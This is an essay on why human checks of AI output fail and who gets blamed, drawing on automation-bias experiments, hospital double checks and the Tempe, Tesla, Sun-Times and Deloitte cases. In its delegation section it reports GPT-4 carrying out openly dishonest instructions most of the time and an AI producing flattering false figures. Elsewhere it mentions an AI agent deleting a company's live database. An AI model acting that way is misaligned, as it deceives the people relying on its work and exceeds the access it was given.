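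This doesn't prove that the students in pairs tried less hard, because Skitka measured errors, not effort. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to do, and only the pilots could press the buttons. Still, many second reviewers in offices also have other work.

### What the second person can see

The people in an approval chain usually check one after another, so the second person may know what the first one found. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether that matters. Participants searched 320 images made to resemble mammograms for the letter E, which appeared 36 times. Some worked alone, while others believed they were the first or second of two inspectors. (Their computers weren't really connected, and Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining people's results.)

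In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked. People in both positions kept up their effort, spending about as long on each image as those working alone, even though Cymek had told them that only the pair's result would count. People working alone found 40 percent of the letters, and pairs found 71 percent. Two people who each find 40 percent independently should find about 64 percent between them (Cymek says 65 percent, which seems to be a mistake). The pairs found more than that because their members happened to find slightly more individually than people working alone.

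In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made. For the first 240 images, these marks were complete and correct. The marks then stopped, leaving nine unmarked letters in the last 80 images. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, and first inspectors spent 8.9.

People working alone spent only 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the time spent by either first or second inspectors, so the gap between the two does not prove that second inspectors slack off. Part of the gap may come from first inspectors trying harder because they knew a partner would see their marks. The second inspection was still well worth having, because in the last 80 images pairs found 67 percent of the letters and people working alone found 36 percent.

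The drawback was more false alarms. Pairs in the second experiment wrongly marked about four places over the whole session, compared with fewer than two for a person working alone. The second inspectors averaged only 0.4 of these false alarms each, which suggests that they had become reluctant to add marks of their own.

The 2018 pairs may have slackened when these mostly didn't because they were doing several tasks at once. Cymek also describes previous experiments in which the first checker's apparent skill mattered. People who proofread a document after a highly reliable reader spent less time on it and missed more errors than people who read it alone, but those who followed a less reliable reader didn't. In another experiment, on flaws in copper parts, the first inspector caught only 66 percent, and there was no sign that second inspectors slackened, even when they expected a very experienced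 partner.

People seem to adjust their effort to what they think it will add. That is sensible up to a point, since a second check on very good work finds little. But reviewers learn how good the first checker is from the errors they find in the checked work, and reviewers who have started to skim will find fewer.

### When the first checker is a machine

A reviewer of AI output often checks work after a system that is nearly always right. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) simulated this with 42 students who searched pictures of 320 circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others saw marks that they believed came from a robot arm that had inspected the boards first. The robot's inspection was staged, and the experimenters had prepared the marks. The marks covered every defect on the first 240 boards but left out five on the last 80.

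People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.30. The two groups spent the same time searching and looked at almost the same area of the boards. They also reported similar levels of effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the second group kept looking but took in less of what they saw. If so, an audit trail of how long each reviewer had a file open would not have revealed the difference.

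The evidence for this is weak. With so few participants, the difference is statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction.

The robot also did far more good than harm. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so the robot and the average student together found about 94, or 98 percent, while students working alone found about 80 percent. But students who worked after the robot caught only 66 percent of the five defects it had missed, compared with 85 percent for students working alone. If they had searched as attentively as those working alone, an average of 0.77 defects would have got through instead of 1.70.

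Skitka had found the same combination in another experiment with 80 students and the simulated aircraft. Students with the computerised aid responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although Skitka had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were.

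*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. This fits the idea that people diffuse responsibility to machines as well as to colleagues, but it is only a correlation. Students who had made mistakes may have been more inclined to see the task as the machine's responsibility.

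A low error rate in the consulting firm's finished reports is therefore poor evidence that anyone is reviewing them well. The AI system may be making fewer mistakes while reviewers check its work less carefully than before.

### Double checks on hospital wards

Most of these experiments used students who worked for an hour or two on artificial tasks with little at stake. Their partners were strangers, and nobody had a boss in the chain. Cymek and colleagues think the laboratory may make the effect look smaller than it is, because participants assume someone is watching them. Hospitals provide evidence from trained staff doing real work, since many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it.

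In 2016, observers in a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Another member of the research team then compared each dose with the patient's records, without knowing whether anyone had double-checked it. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses when they did the required check and 71 when they skipped it or left it incomplete. (The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing.)

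The hospital's policy required the two nurses to check independently, without telling each other what they expected to find. They did so for 36 doses, or 1 percent. For 92.5 percent, the second nurse did a "primed" check, in which the first had already shared at least part of the answer, such as the name of the drug. The study therefore provides little evidence about independent checks. It does show that the policy rarely produced them, even though staff nearly always did some kind of check.

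The evidence is limited even for primed checks. Only 231 doses lacked a full check, so the results are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in errors to a small increase. The time required is clearer. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which adds up to about 133 hours of nursing a day across the hospital.

Double checks looked more effective where the hospital didn't require them. Nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of these doses and made 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 when they worked alone. Perhaps people check properly when they have doubts. But nurses who ask for a double check may also be more careful in general, and they were less likely to be doing something else at the time.

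A randomised simulation avoids that problem. Researchers planted errors for 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found them, compared with two of the 22 told to single-check. An older comparison on real wards, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. Double-checking helped in both studies, but two thirds of the pairs who double-checked still missed the planted errors, and the older study's researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients.

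Double checks catch so few errors partly because people skip steps and partly because they miss errors in the steps they do check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could still have stopped at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, including 14 where the two nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

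Diffusion of responsibility is only one possible reason for poor checking. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to double-checking. A consulting firm that gives its reviewer four minutes per report could expect poor checking even if nobody else checked the reports.

### Does having to answer restore the effort?

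The best support for the premise about care comes from the remaining pairs in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, who did the same task with the same kind of partner but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They monitored about as well as people working alone, and together they found more failures. Knowing that someone could tell what each of them had done was enough, even without the penalty that makes the effort worthwhile in the economists' models.

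Other studies also suggest that accountability improves performance. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students picked out targets in a simulated battle, with help from an aid that was right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but not if the experimenters had made them accountable. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins cites an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as further evidence of improved performance. Wilkins also cites work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which accountability reduced some biases and made people think in more complex ways.

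Professional pilots were harder to influence. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern airliners fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already *felt* accountable for how they performed and used the automation checked more and made fewer errors. Perhaps those pilots were more conscientious. An experimenter's request may also add little for people whose work already involves licences, inspections and passengers. However, the risk of losing their licences did not stop the lawyers in the AI citation cases from relying on one another.

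Having to explain a decision can also encourage people to defend it instead of getting it right. A reviewer who learns only after approving a report that someone will ask about it has good reason to look for evidence that the approval was sound. It is more useful to tell reviewers before they decide that they will have to explain their decision, while they can still check the accounts.

What the reviewer has to explain also matters. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, asks whether people judge better when others scrutinise how they reached a decision or only how it turned out. There is a practical case for scrutinising how reviewers check AI output. Most drafts turn out fine even if the reviewer never looks, so feedback on outcomes alone would teach them that skimming works. Feedback on the process, such as whether they traced a particular figure, could arrive the same day.

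### Leaving the wrongdoing to the AI system

Besides overlooking errors, people who direct an AI system can use it to put some distance between themselves and something they know is wrong. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this with more than 8,000 people. In the main task, participants saw a die roll and reported the result, and they earned more money for reporting a higher number.

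According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where several of the researchers work, 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported the number themselves. When others had a machine report it for them, honesty depended greatly on how they gave the machine instructions.

| How participants reported the die roll | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported it themselves | 95% |
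| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose whether to train it on an honest, partly dishonest or dishonest player | About half |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

People cheated more when they could be less precise about what they wanted. Someone who can turn a dial towards profit doesn't have to write "report a six when I roll a two". Similarly, an analyst who asks for a report that "makes the strongest case for the purchase" may get a false, flattering growth figure without having asked for one.

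The experiments also measured how often agents carried out openly dishonest instructions from participants. In the die-roll task, human agents did so 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 93 percent of the time. In a second task, about evading tax, the rates were 26 and 61 percent. These are old models, and current ones may refuse more often. But a human assistant who objects is a check that no organisation chart shows, and a firm that replaces the assistant with an AI system may lose that check without noticing.

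A line in the user's prompt that specifically forbade cheating in that task worked better than the other safeguards the researchers tried. General encouragement to behave ethically was much less effective. A firm could require similarly specific instructions, such as telling the system to take every figure from the accounts and leave a gap where it can't. Keeping the analyst's prompt in the audit trail would also make it harder to disown a vague instruction. However, the experiments used die rolls for small payments, which is very different from preparing a client report, and an analyst who expects a manager to read the prompt might write a different one.

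### Arranging the second check

The evidence favours having the second person reach their own answer before they see the first person's. The consulting firm could give its reviewer the manufacturer's accounts and ask for last year's sales growth before showing them the draft. Neither the AI system nor the analyst would then influence the reviewer's answer. This takes longer than reading and approving the draft, so the firm would have to reserve it for important figures. The evidence from the Sydney nurses suggests that a written rule wouldn't be enough. Software that hides the draft until the reviewer has entered a number would be harder to get around.

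Each reviewer should also expect feedback on their own work. Planted errors are one way to provide it, and they also keep the first checker from seeming perfect, because the reviewer keeps encountering mistakes. According to Cymek, airport X-ray equipment similarly adds images of fake threats to the scans, because screeners are worse at spotting things they almost never see.

Another approach is to give people separate jobs. The reviewer could trace the figures while the manager checks how the report interprets them, for instance whether the growth came from ordinary sales. Nobody could then assume that a colleague was doing the same work, and the two would be less likely to both miss something like the warehouse sale. But only one person would be looking for each kind of error. With the numbers used earlier, one reviewer would catch 70 percent of false figures, while two working independently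 would catch 91 percent. Separate jobs are the better choice only if sharing the same job would push each person's rate below 45 percent.

Warning people about automation bias helps somewhat. In Skitka's experiment with one- and two-person crews, those taught about both kinds of error followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for crews with ordinary training. The teaching did not help crews catch events that the aid failed to announce. Telling crews that they must verify every instruction did not help either, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. This requirement will therefore probably do more to stop people from acting on false alerts than to help them notice problems the AI fails to report.

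The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, in which AI identifies people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), as published by the European Commission, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. When this takes effect in December 2027, either person will be able to stop a false match. If each rejects 70 percent of false matches and their misses are independent, together they reject 91 percent.

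The word "separately" is the most valuable part of the rule, but the Article doesn't explain it. Two officers at different desks are in one sense separate even if the second can see that the first has clicked "confirmed". The evidence from mammogram-like images and medicines suggests that the second officer should not see that. Even officers who never communicate both start from the system's judgement that the faces match. To make their judgements more independent of the system, an organisation could show each officer the camera image beside several similar faces, without saying which one the system chose, and sometimes leave out the face the system chose.

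The rule also causes more genuine matches to be rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects 10 percent of them, the two together will reject 19 percent, because both must confirm a match. That could matter a great deal in a search for a missing child. Article 14(5) lets EU or national law drop the requirement for a second person where it would be disproportionate, but only for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Those are probably the fields where organisations will use such systems most and where a false match can lead to an arrest.

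## Which person in the chain gets the blame

Once the EU's rule on biometric identification takes effect, a system's logs will have to include the names of the two officers who confirmed a match, but need not include the names of whoever bought the system or decided how many matches an officer should check per hour. If a false match leads to a wrongful arrest, an investigation that starts from the logs will look at the officers first and may not go on to examine anyone else.

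The people nearest the harm then get nearly all the blame, though somebody further up may be more at fault.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash by collapsing, which protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology.

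One of Elish's two main cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

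The operators did make that mistake, but the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level that mattered, and the tank they judged it from stayed full. Somebody had left the valves for the backup supply closed after a test two days earlier, and no control room indicator showed this. Managers had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble but had chosen to keep the reactor running.

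The other case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the knowledge and the time to recover. But the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and stopped announcing a stall. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the computer accepted the readings again and the stall warning returned, so the correct move seemed to make things worse. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane, but American news reports opened with the pilots' role.

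Elish sees this as more than ordinary scapegoating, because the rules can produce the result without anyone looking for a culprit. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. An autopilot that hands over the controls with that much notice has therefore not malfunctioned, which leaves only the pilot to blame. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

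The consulting firm's AI vendor could use the same reasoning. If its terms require a person to check every draft, it could argue that the product worked as described even when a draft contained a false growth figure, and that the reviewer is at fault. Tesla made a similar proposal in 2015, suggesting that drivers "sign off" on each automatic lane change by using the turn signal.

The technicians who operated the Therac-25 radiation machine, by contrast, mostly escaped blame. The overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. The machine had also indicated that it had not delivered the dose, so the technicians could hardly have known that they were overdosing patients. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely just after a highly publicised accident. The comparison also suggests that operators are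 more exposed to blame when they could see that something was wrong, even if they couldn't tell what.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea and drew largely on how the American press covered them. The cases show that blame can fall on the nearest person, but not how often it does.

### Doctors as liability sinks

*Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and Porter, 2024) discusses a related problem in medicine, where the clinician who uses an AI system may end up legally liable for its mistakes.

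If an AI system misses a tumour on a scan and the doctor accepts the result, a sensible lawyer would start with a claim against the doctor or the hospital. The doctor has met the patient, owes them a duty of care and made the final decision. The software's developer has had no dealings with the patient, who would need expert evidence to show that its code was defective.

The Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors accused of wrongdoing, funded the work by Lawton and colleagues and has published its own report on the subject. According to Developments Today's *AI in Healthcare Raises Liability Concerns*, the society warned in that report that a gap in British law leaves clinicians as the "liability sink" for AI errors, and that both doctors and the National Health Service could face negligence claims. The society has an obvious interest in limiting what doctors owe. Its warning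 may still be right, but it concerns what could happen and doesn't show how many doctors have paid for a software fault.

The liability sink and the moral crumple zone aren't always the same person. A doctor in private practice might have to compensate a patient even though everyone privately agrees that the software was the main problem. An employed reviewer might lose their job without paying any damages. Changing who pays would therefore solve only part of the problem. A hospital could still discipline the wrong person even if the software's manufacturer, or a fund that pools the risk, compensated the patient.

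### When the nearest person is at fault

Being close to the harm doesn't excuse a person either. The last person to handle an output often had the job of stopping it, and sometimes didn't do that job.

One way to judge whether a person in the chain is to blame is to imagine a careful, competent person in the same position, with the same time, tools, information and orders. If the careful person would probably have prevented the harm, the real person bears some blame. If the harm would probably have happened anyway, blaming the real person for it means blaming them for the position they held.

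By this test, the consulting firm's reviewer is not to blame for missing the true growth figure, but would be to blame for ticking "figures traced" without tracing them. If the firm had given the reviewer the accounts and half an hour to check them, it would be fair to blame the reviewer for missing the figure too.

The imaginary replacement has to be a careful *human being*. Elish cites research showing that pilots' awareness generally declines as automation increases, and that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency. Even a conscientious person will sometimes stop paying attention to a system that almost never fails, so an organisation that relies on constant attention has designed a job that nobody can do for long.

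The same test applies to people further from the output. If a careful department head would have given reviewers access to the accounts, a head who didn't is also at fault. That doesn't reduce a reviewer's fault for falsely marking the output as checked.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, records that the automated system was driving at the time and that the operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes. The operator's job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

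The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, told the NTSB that she had been monitoring the self-driving system's screen and had not used either of her phones until she called 911. But a camera inside the car had filmed her looking down, and evidence later showed her personal phone had been streaming a television show, according to the Phoenix New Times. A careful operator would have had a much better chance of seeing Herzberg in time, so Vasquez deserved a good deal of blame.

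She was also the last safeguard left, because Uber had removed or never built the others.

| Safeguard | What had happened to it |
|---|---|
| The Volvo's automatic braking | Uber had disabled it because it was incompatible with the self-driving system |
| Uber's own detection software | It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before |
| A second safety driver | Uber had cut the crew from two to one less than five months earlier |
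| Safety management | The test unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan |
| The remaining safety driver | She was looking at her phone |

According to Smart Cities Dive, the software lost those 4.4 seconds because Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk, so it kept switching between labels such as "vehicle" and "other" and couldn't predict Herzberg's path. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified her and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber also acknowledged that it had underestimated how hard the operators' job would be, according to Streetsblog USA.

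Vasquez was blamed long before most of this was public. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. The NTSB's first report on the software and the disabled braking came out two months later.

The local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk wrote back that she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Yavapai County Attorney, 2019). She did not explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. Her decision removed the conflict of interest, and the case against the driver, Vasquez, went back to the local prosecutor. Vasquez eventually took a plea and was sentenced, while Uber faced no criminal charge. Uber had already settled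 with Herzberg's family when Polk announced her decision (Fortune, 2019).

So Vasquez was a moral crumple zone only in part. She neglected a duty she was able to perform, and it was reasonable to hold her to account for that. But an attentive second driver or better software could also have saved Herzberg, and it was foreseeable that an operator working alone might get distracted. The criminal case had consequences for Vasquez but none for the people who had decided that one operator was enough. Polk may have had good legal reasons for not charging the company, since a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that it had committed a specific crime. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the obstacle was the law or the evidence.

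### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury in Florida divided the blame for another crash very differently. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

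Tesla argued that the distracted driver, McGee, was entirely at fault. The jury disagreed, Claims Journal (2025) reported, and found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

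| | McGee | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responsibility | 67% | 33% |
| Share of about $129 million in compensation | About $86 million | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages | None (not a defendant at trial) | $200 million |
| Outcome | Settled before the trial | Owes about $243 million under the judgment |

The percentages apply only to the compensation. The punitive damages were for Tesla's own conduct, and the jury didn't cut them to a third to match Tesla's share of the fault. Tesla therefore owes nearly twice the total compensatory damages, even though McGee was more to blame for the crash.

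The plaintiffs didn't deny that McGee had driven badly. They argued that Tesla could have made a distracted driver less dangerous by limiting where drivers could use Autopilot, adding a camera to check that they were watching the road, and making the car brake automatically for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

Several business groups make the best case for Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), which supports the company's appeal. They argue that McGee had overridden the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. They also say that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Florida law judges a design by what was possible at the time of manufacture. If they are right, even a careful manufacturer's car would have hit the SUV, and Tesla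 is being blamed for making an unusually advanced product. The jury evidently thought a careful manufacturer would have done more.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief in July 2026 asking the court to throw out the judgment. Failing that, they want it to limit the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

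Even if the verdict stands, the amount Tesla owes is in dispute. According to *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case* (2025), an Associated Press story in Lincoln Daily News, Tesla thought a pre-trial agreement would reduce the total to $172 million. Tesla would owe that amount if the agreement capped punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensation. The plaintiffs say the multiple applies to all the compensation, including McGee's share. Three times $129 million is $387 million, so on their reading the cap would not reduce the total.

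Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries. One verdict is weak evidence for that, especially as this jury still assigned two thirds of the responsibility to the driver. Much of the contrast with Tempe also comes from the type of case. A civil jury can split responsibility between a driver and a company, and the plaintiffs can demand the company's internal documents, whereas a criminal court decides whether each defendant is guilty. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, so no jury had to assign it a percentage of the responsibility for her death.

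### Whom workers blame

A September 2026 survey gives some idea of how people assign blame when AI output passes through an organisation. Tilo (2026), in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*, reports that TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment, polled 514 American workers in fields such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. They read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. The procedure was randomly assigned to be a person's work, a reviewed AI draft or an unreviewed AI draft.

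| Who wrote the procedure | Blamed company leadership or the safety department |
|---|---|
| AI, with no review | 56% |
| A person | 49% |
| AI, with a review | 39% |

When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, only 9 percent of these workers blamed the employee who had handled the document.

If about 171 people read each version, the 17-percentage-point gap between the reviewed and unreviewed AI drafts is too large to be due to chance. The seven-point gap between the unreviewed AI draft and the human one could easily be chance. So the survey is better evidence that a review matters than that people judge AI drafts more harshly than human ones.

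Respondents blamed the people in charge less when a reviewer was added. That could be fair, because leaders who arrange a proper review have done more of their duty. But a nominal review might protect them from blame just as well, which is what Ben Green feared about human oversight of government algorithms. The published figures don't show whom respondents blamed instead, or whether they would have cared how much time the reviewer had.

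Leaders may also overestimate how often review happens. In the same survey, 74 percent of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents, but only 23 percent of safety professionals agreed. After an accident, a leader who believes a review took place will look for a careless reviewer, even though nobody may have reviewed the document. Only 18 percent of workers said their workplace had a formal policy on who is accountable for such errors.

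The sponsor sells safety equipment, and its vice president used the results to call for a named person to sign off on each document. The respondents might also get hurt or blamed themselves, which may have made them more willing to blame people above them. Managers who investigate a real accident might judge differently, particularly if they would otherwise have to blame their own decisions.

### Does a record make scapegoating easier?

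A critic could reasonably say that documentation makes it easier to blame whoever signed last. The consulting firm's audit trail has three names in it, and the last is the manager's, so a department head who wants someone to blame can quickly find a name. Without the trail, the department head would have to ask how the report was produced, and somebody might mention the four-minute reviews.

Defenders reply that a full record exposes everyone, including whoever set the workload, chose the tools and imposed the deadline. Some court cases support them. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the lawyers' emails and drafts cleared an associate whose name was on a false filing and exposed a senior partner who had barely looked at it.

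The Tempe case shows what happens when the driver's actions are better recorded than the company's decisions. A camera filmed Vasquez, the driver, and the footage was on television within days. There was no such footage of Uber's decision to do without a second driver, and federal investigators had to piece together the company's side. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) wasn't complete until November 2019, eight months after Polk had cleared the company. Press accounts name the driver but usually attribute the other decisions simply to "Uber".

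The people higher up may also control the record. At Three Mile Island, the plant's managers had workers cut corners when testing valves and documenting the tests. In the Florida case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered it. According to Electrek, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

The defenders' reply therefore holds only if the record covers decisions about the process as well as decisions about each output. Medsker and Virmani similarly argue that when an AI agent deletes a company's live database, calling this "autonomous behavior" hides the role of the people who set its permissions and authorised its use. The consulting firm could log such decisions the same way as approvals, as in these invented entries.

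| Entry | Name |
|---|---|
| Review time set at four minutes per report, to clear a backlog | Department head |
| Reviewer's request for access to client accounts refused, on grounds of cost | Department head |
| Deadline moved forward by two days at the client's request | Manager |

An investigator who reads these entries beside the three original ones would have a hard time blaming the reviewer alone.

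A full record also makes it possible to compare people who work under the same conditions. Suppose the firm plants 100 false figures in the drafts that each of its five reviewers receives. If all five miss between 60 and 70, the likeliest explanation is the four minutes or the missing accounts, and replacing one of them would change little. If four miss about 20 and the fifth misses 70, the fifth has some explaining to do. One entry about one bad report can't distinguish between these situations. (All five might be equally careless, of course, so the firm should also check whether the results improve when reviewers have more time.)

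But exposing a decision doesn't guarantee that whoever made it will face consequences. When Polk cleared Uber, the public had known for nine months that the company had switched off the Volvo's automatic braking. The firm also still chooses who investigates, and it may well choose the department head.

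## Errors that fall between roles, and naming one person for the whole

Suppose an outside investigator looks into the consulting firm's report and finds that everybody did their job. The analyst took the 14 percent growth figure from the manufacturer's accounts, the reviewer traced it to the right page, and the manager confirmed the tracing. But that figure includes the one-off sale of a warehouse. Nobody's job was to ask what the growth consisted of, so the client still overpays.

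Even when each role in a chain has a defined duty, as the argument for approval chains requires, a task can belong to none of them. This isn't quite a responsibility void, in which nobody is at fault, because whoever drew up the list of jobs could have noticed the omission, though the audit trail doesn't lead to that person.

### Ten invented books

On Sunday 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* came with a 64-page supplement called "Heat Index", which recommended 15 books for the summer. Ten of the books did not exist, but the list credited them to real authors. One was a novel about Seoul's underground economy, attributed to Min Jin Lee. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had produced the list with an AI tool for King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells comics, columns and supplements to newspapers. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* distributed the supplement too.

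| Who handled it | What they checked | What they relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Buscaglia | Not the AI tool's list | The tool |
| King Features | Unknown | A policy that banned writers from creating content with AI |
| The *Sun-Times* circulation department | Not the content | King Features |
| The *Sun-Times* newsroom | Nothing, because it had no part in the supplement | |
| The chief executive of the paper's owner | Not the supplements in any depth | The existing arrangement |

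Bauder (2025) reported in *Newspaper fires writer who used AI to create a summer reading list* that it was unclear who at King Features was responsible for editing Buscaglia's work. On the buyer's side, a spokesman for the newspaper's owner, Chicago Public Media, said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that nobody there had reviewed the supplement. He said the staff didn't normally review such supplements because they came from a newspaper publisher, which the staff assumed had editors.

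Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* calls that expectation not unreasonable. A newspaper can't re-edit every comic strip and puzzle it buys. But the circulation department relied on a check it had never confirmed, and King Features relied on a ban it apparently didn't enforce. Looking up a few of the titles at any stage would have exposed the list.

King Features stopped using Buscaglia, who called himself "fully accountable" and doubted that his career would recover. He is the only person reported to have lost work over the list. The newspaper also lost revenue, because it didn't charge subscribers for the edition, according to CBS News.

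Melissa Bell, the chief executive, published an apology of more than 2,400 words, which covered her decision to let the supplements continue without looking into them closely soon after she took the job in 2024. Telander, in *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, quotes her reasoning: "Let’s not sacrifice any revenue." Bell answered publicly for her part, but there is no report of any penalty.

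Buscaglia deserved a good deal of the blame, since a careful writer would have checked that the books existed. But dropping him didn't fix the newspaper's failure to review the supplement. The newspaper addressed that separately by requiring a new standards team and newsroom editors to review licensed content. Staff cuts may have made such a review harder, since a fifth of the paper's staff had accepted buyouts two months earlier (Connecticut Public, 2025). But the cuts don't explain why there was no review, because the paper hadn't reviewed these supplements before them either.

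### Deloitte's partial refund

Nobody at the *Sun-Times* had the job of checking the supplement. The consulting firm Deloitte had a review process for its reports, but outsiders can't tell who failed to follow it.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024, for about A$440,000, to examine the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. In August 2025, a journalist asked the department about errors that an academic had found in the final report. Deloitte had attributed two works to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court case.

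Letters released by DEWR show that the department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI tools to analyse computer code. Deloitte also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and acknowledged that this had probably contributed to the errors. Deloitte had a policy on telling clients about AI use, but its staff did not inform the department. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the fee. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid.

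In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and took responsibility on the firm's behalf. In her letter (Deloitte, 2025), she conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" but didn't say which processes those were or who should have followed them.

Some individuals probably faced consequences. *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a newspaper article reposted on a blog, cites an anonymous source who said the partner responsible was "retiring". The article doesn't name the partner. The head of the department told senators she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet AI output, but she didn't know how many.

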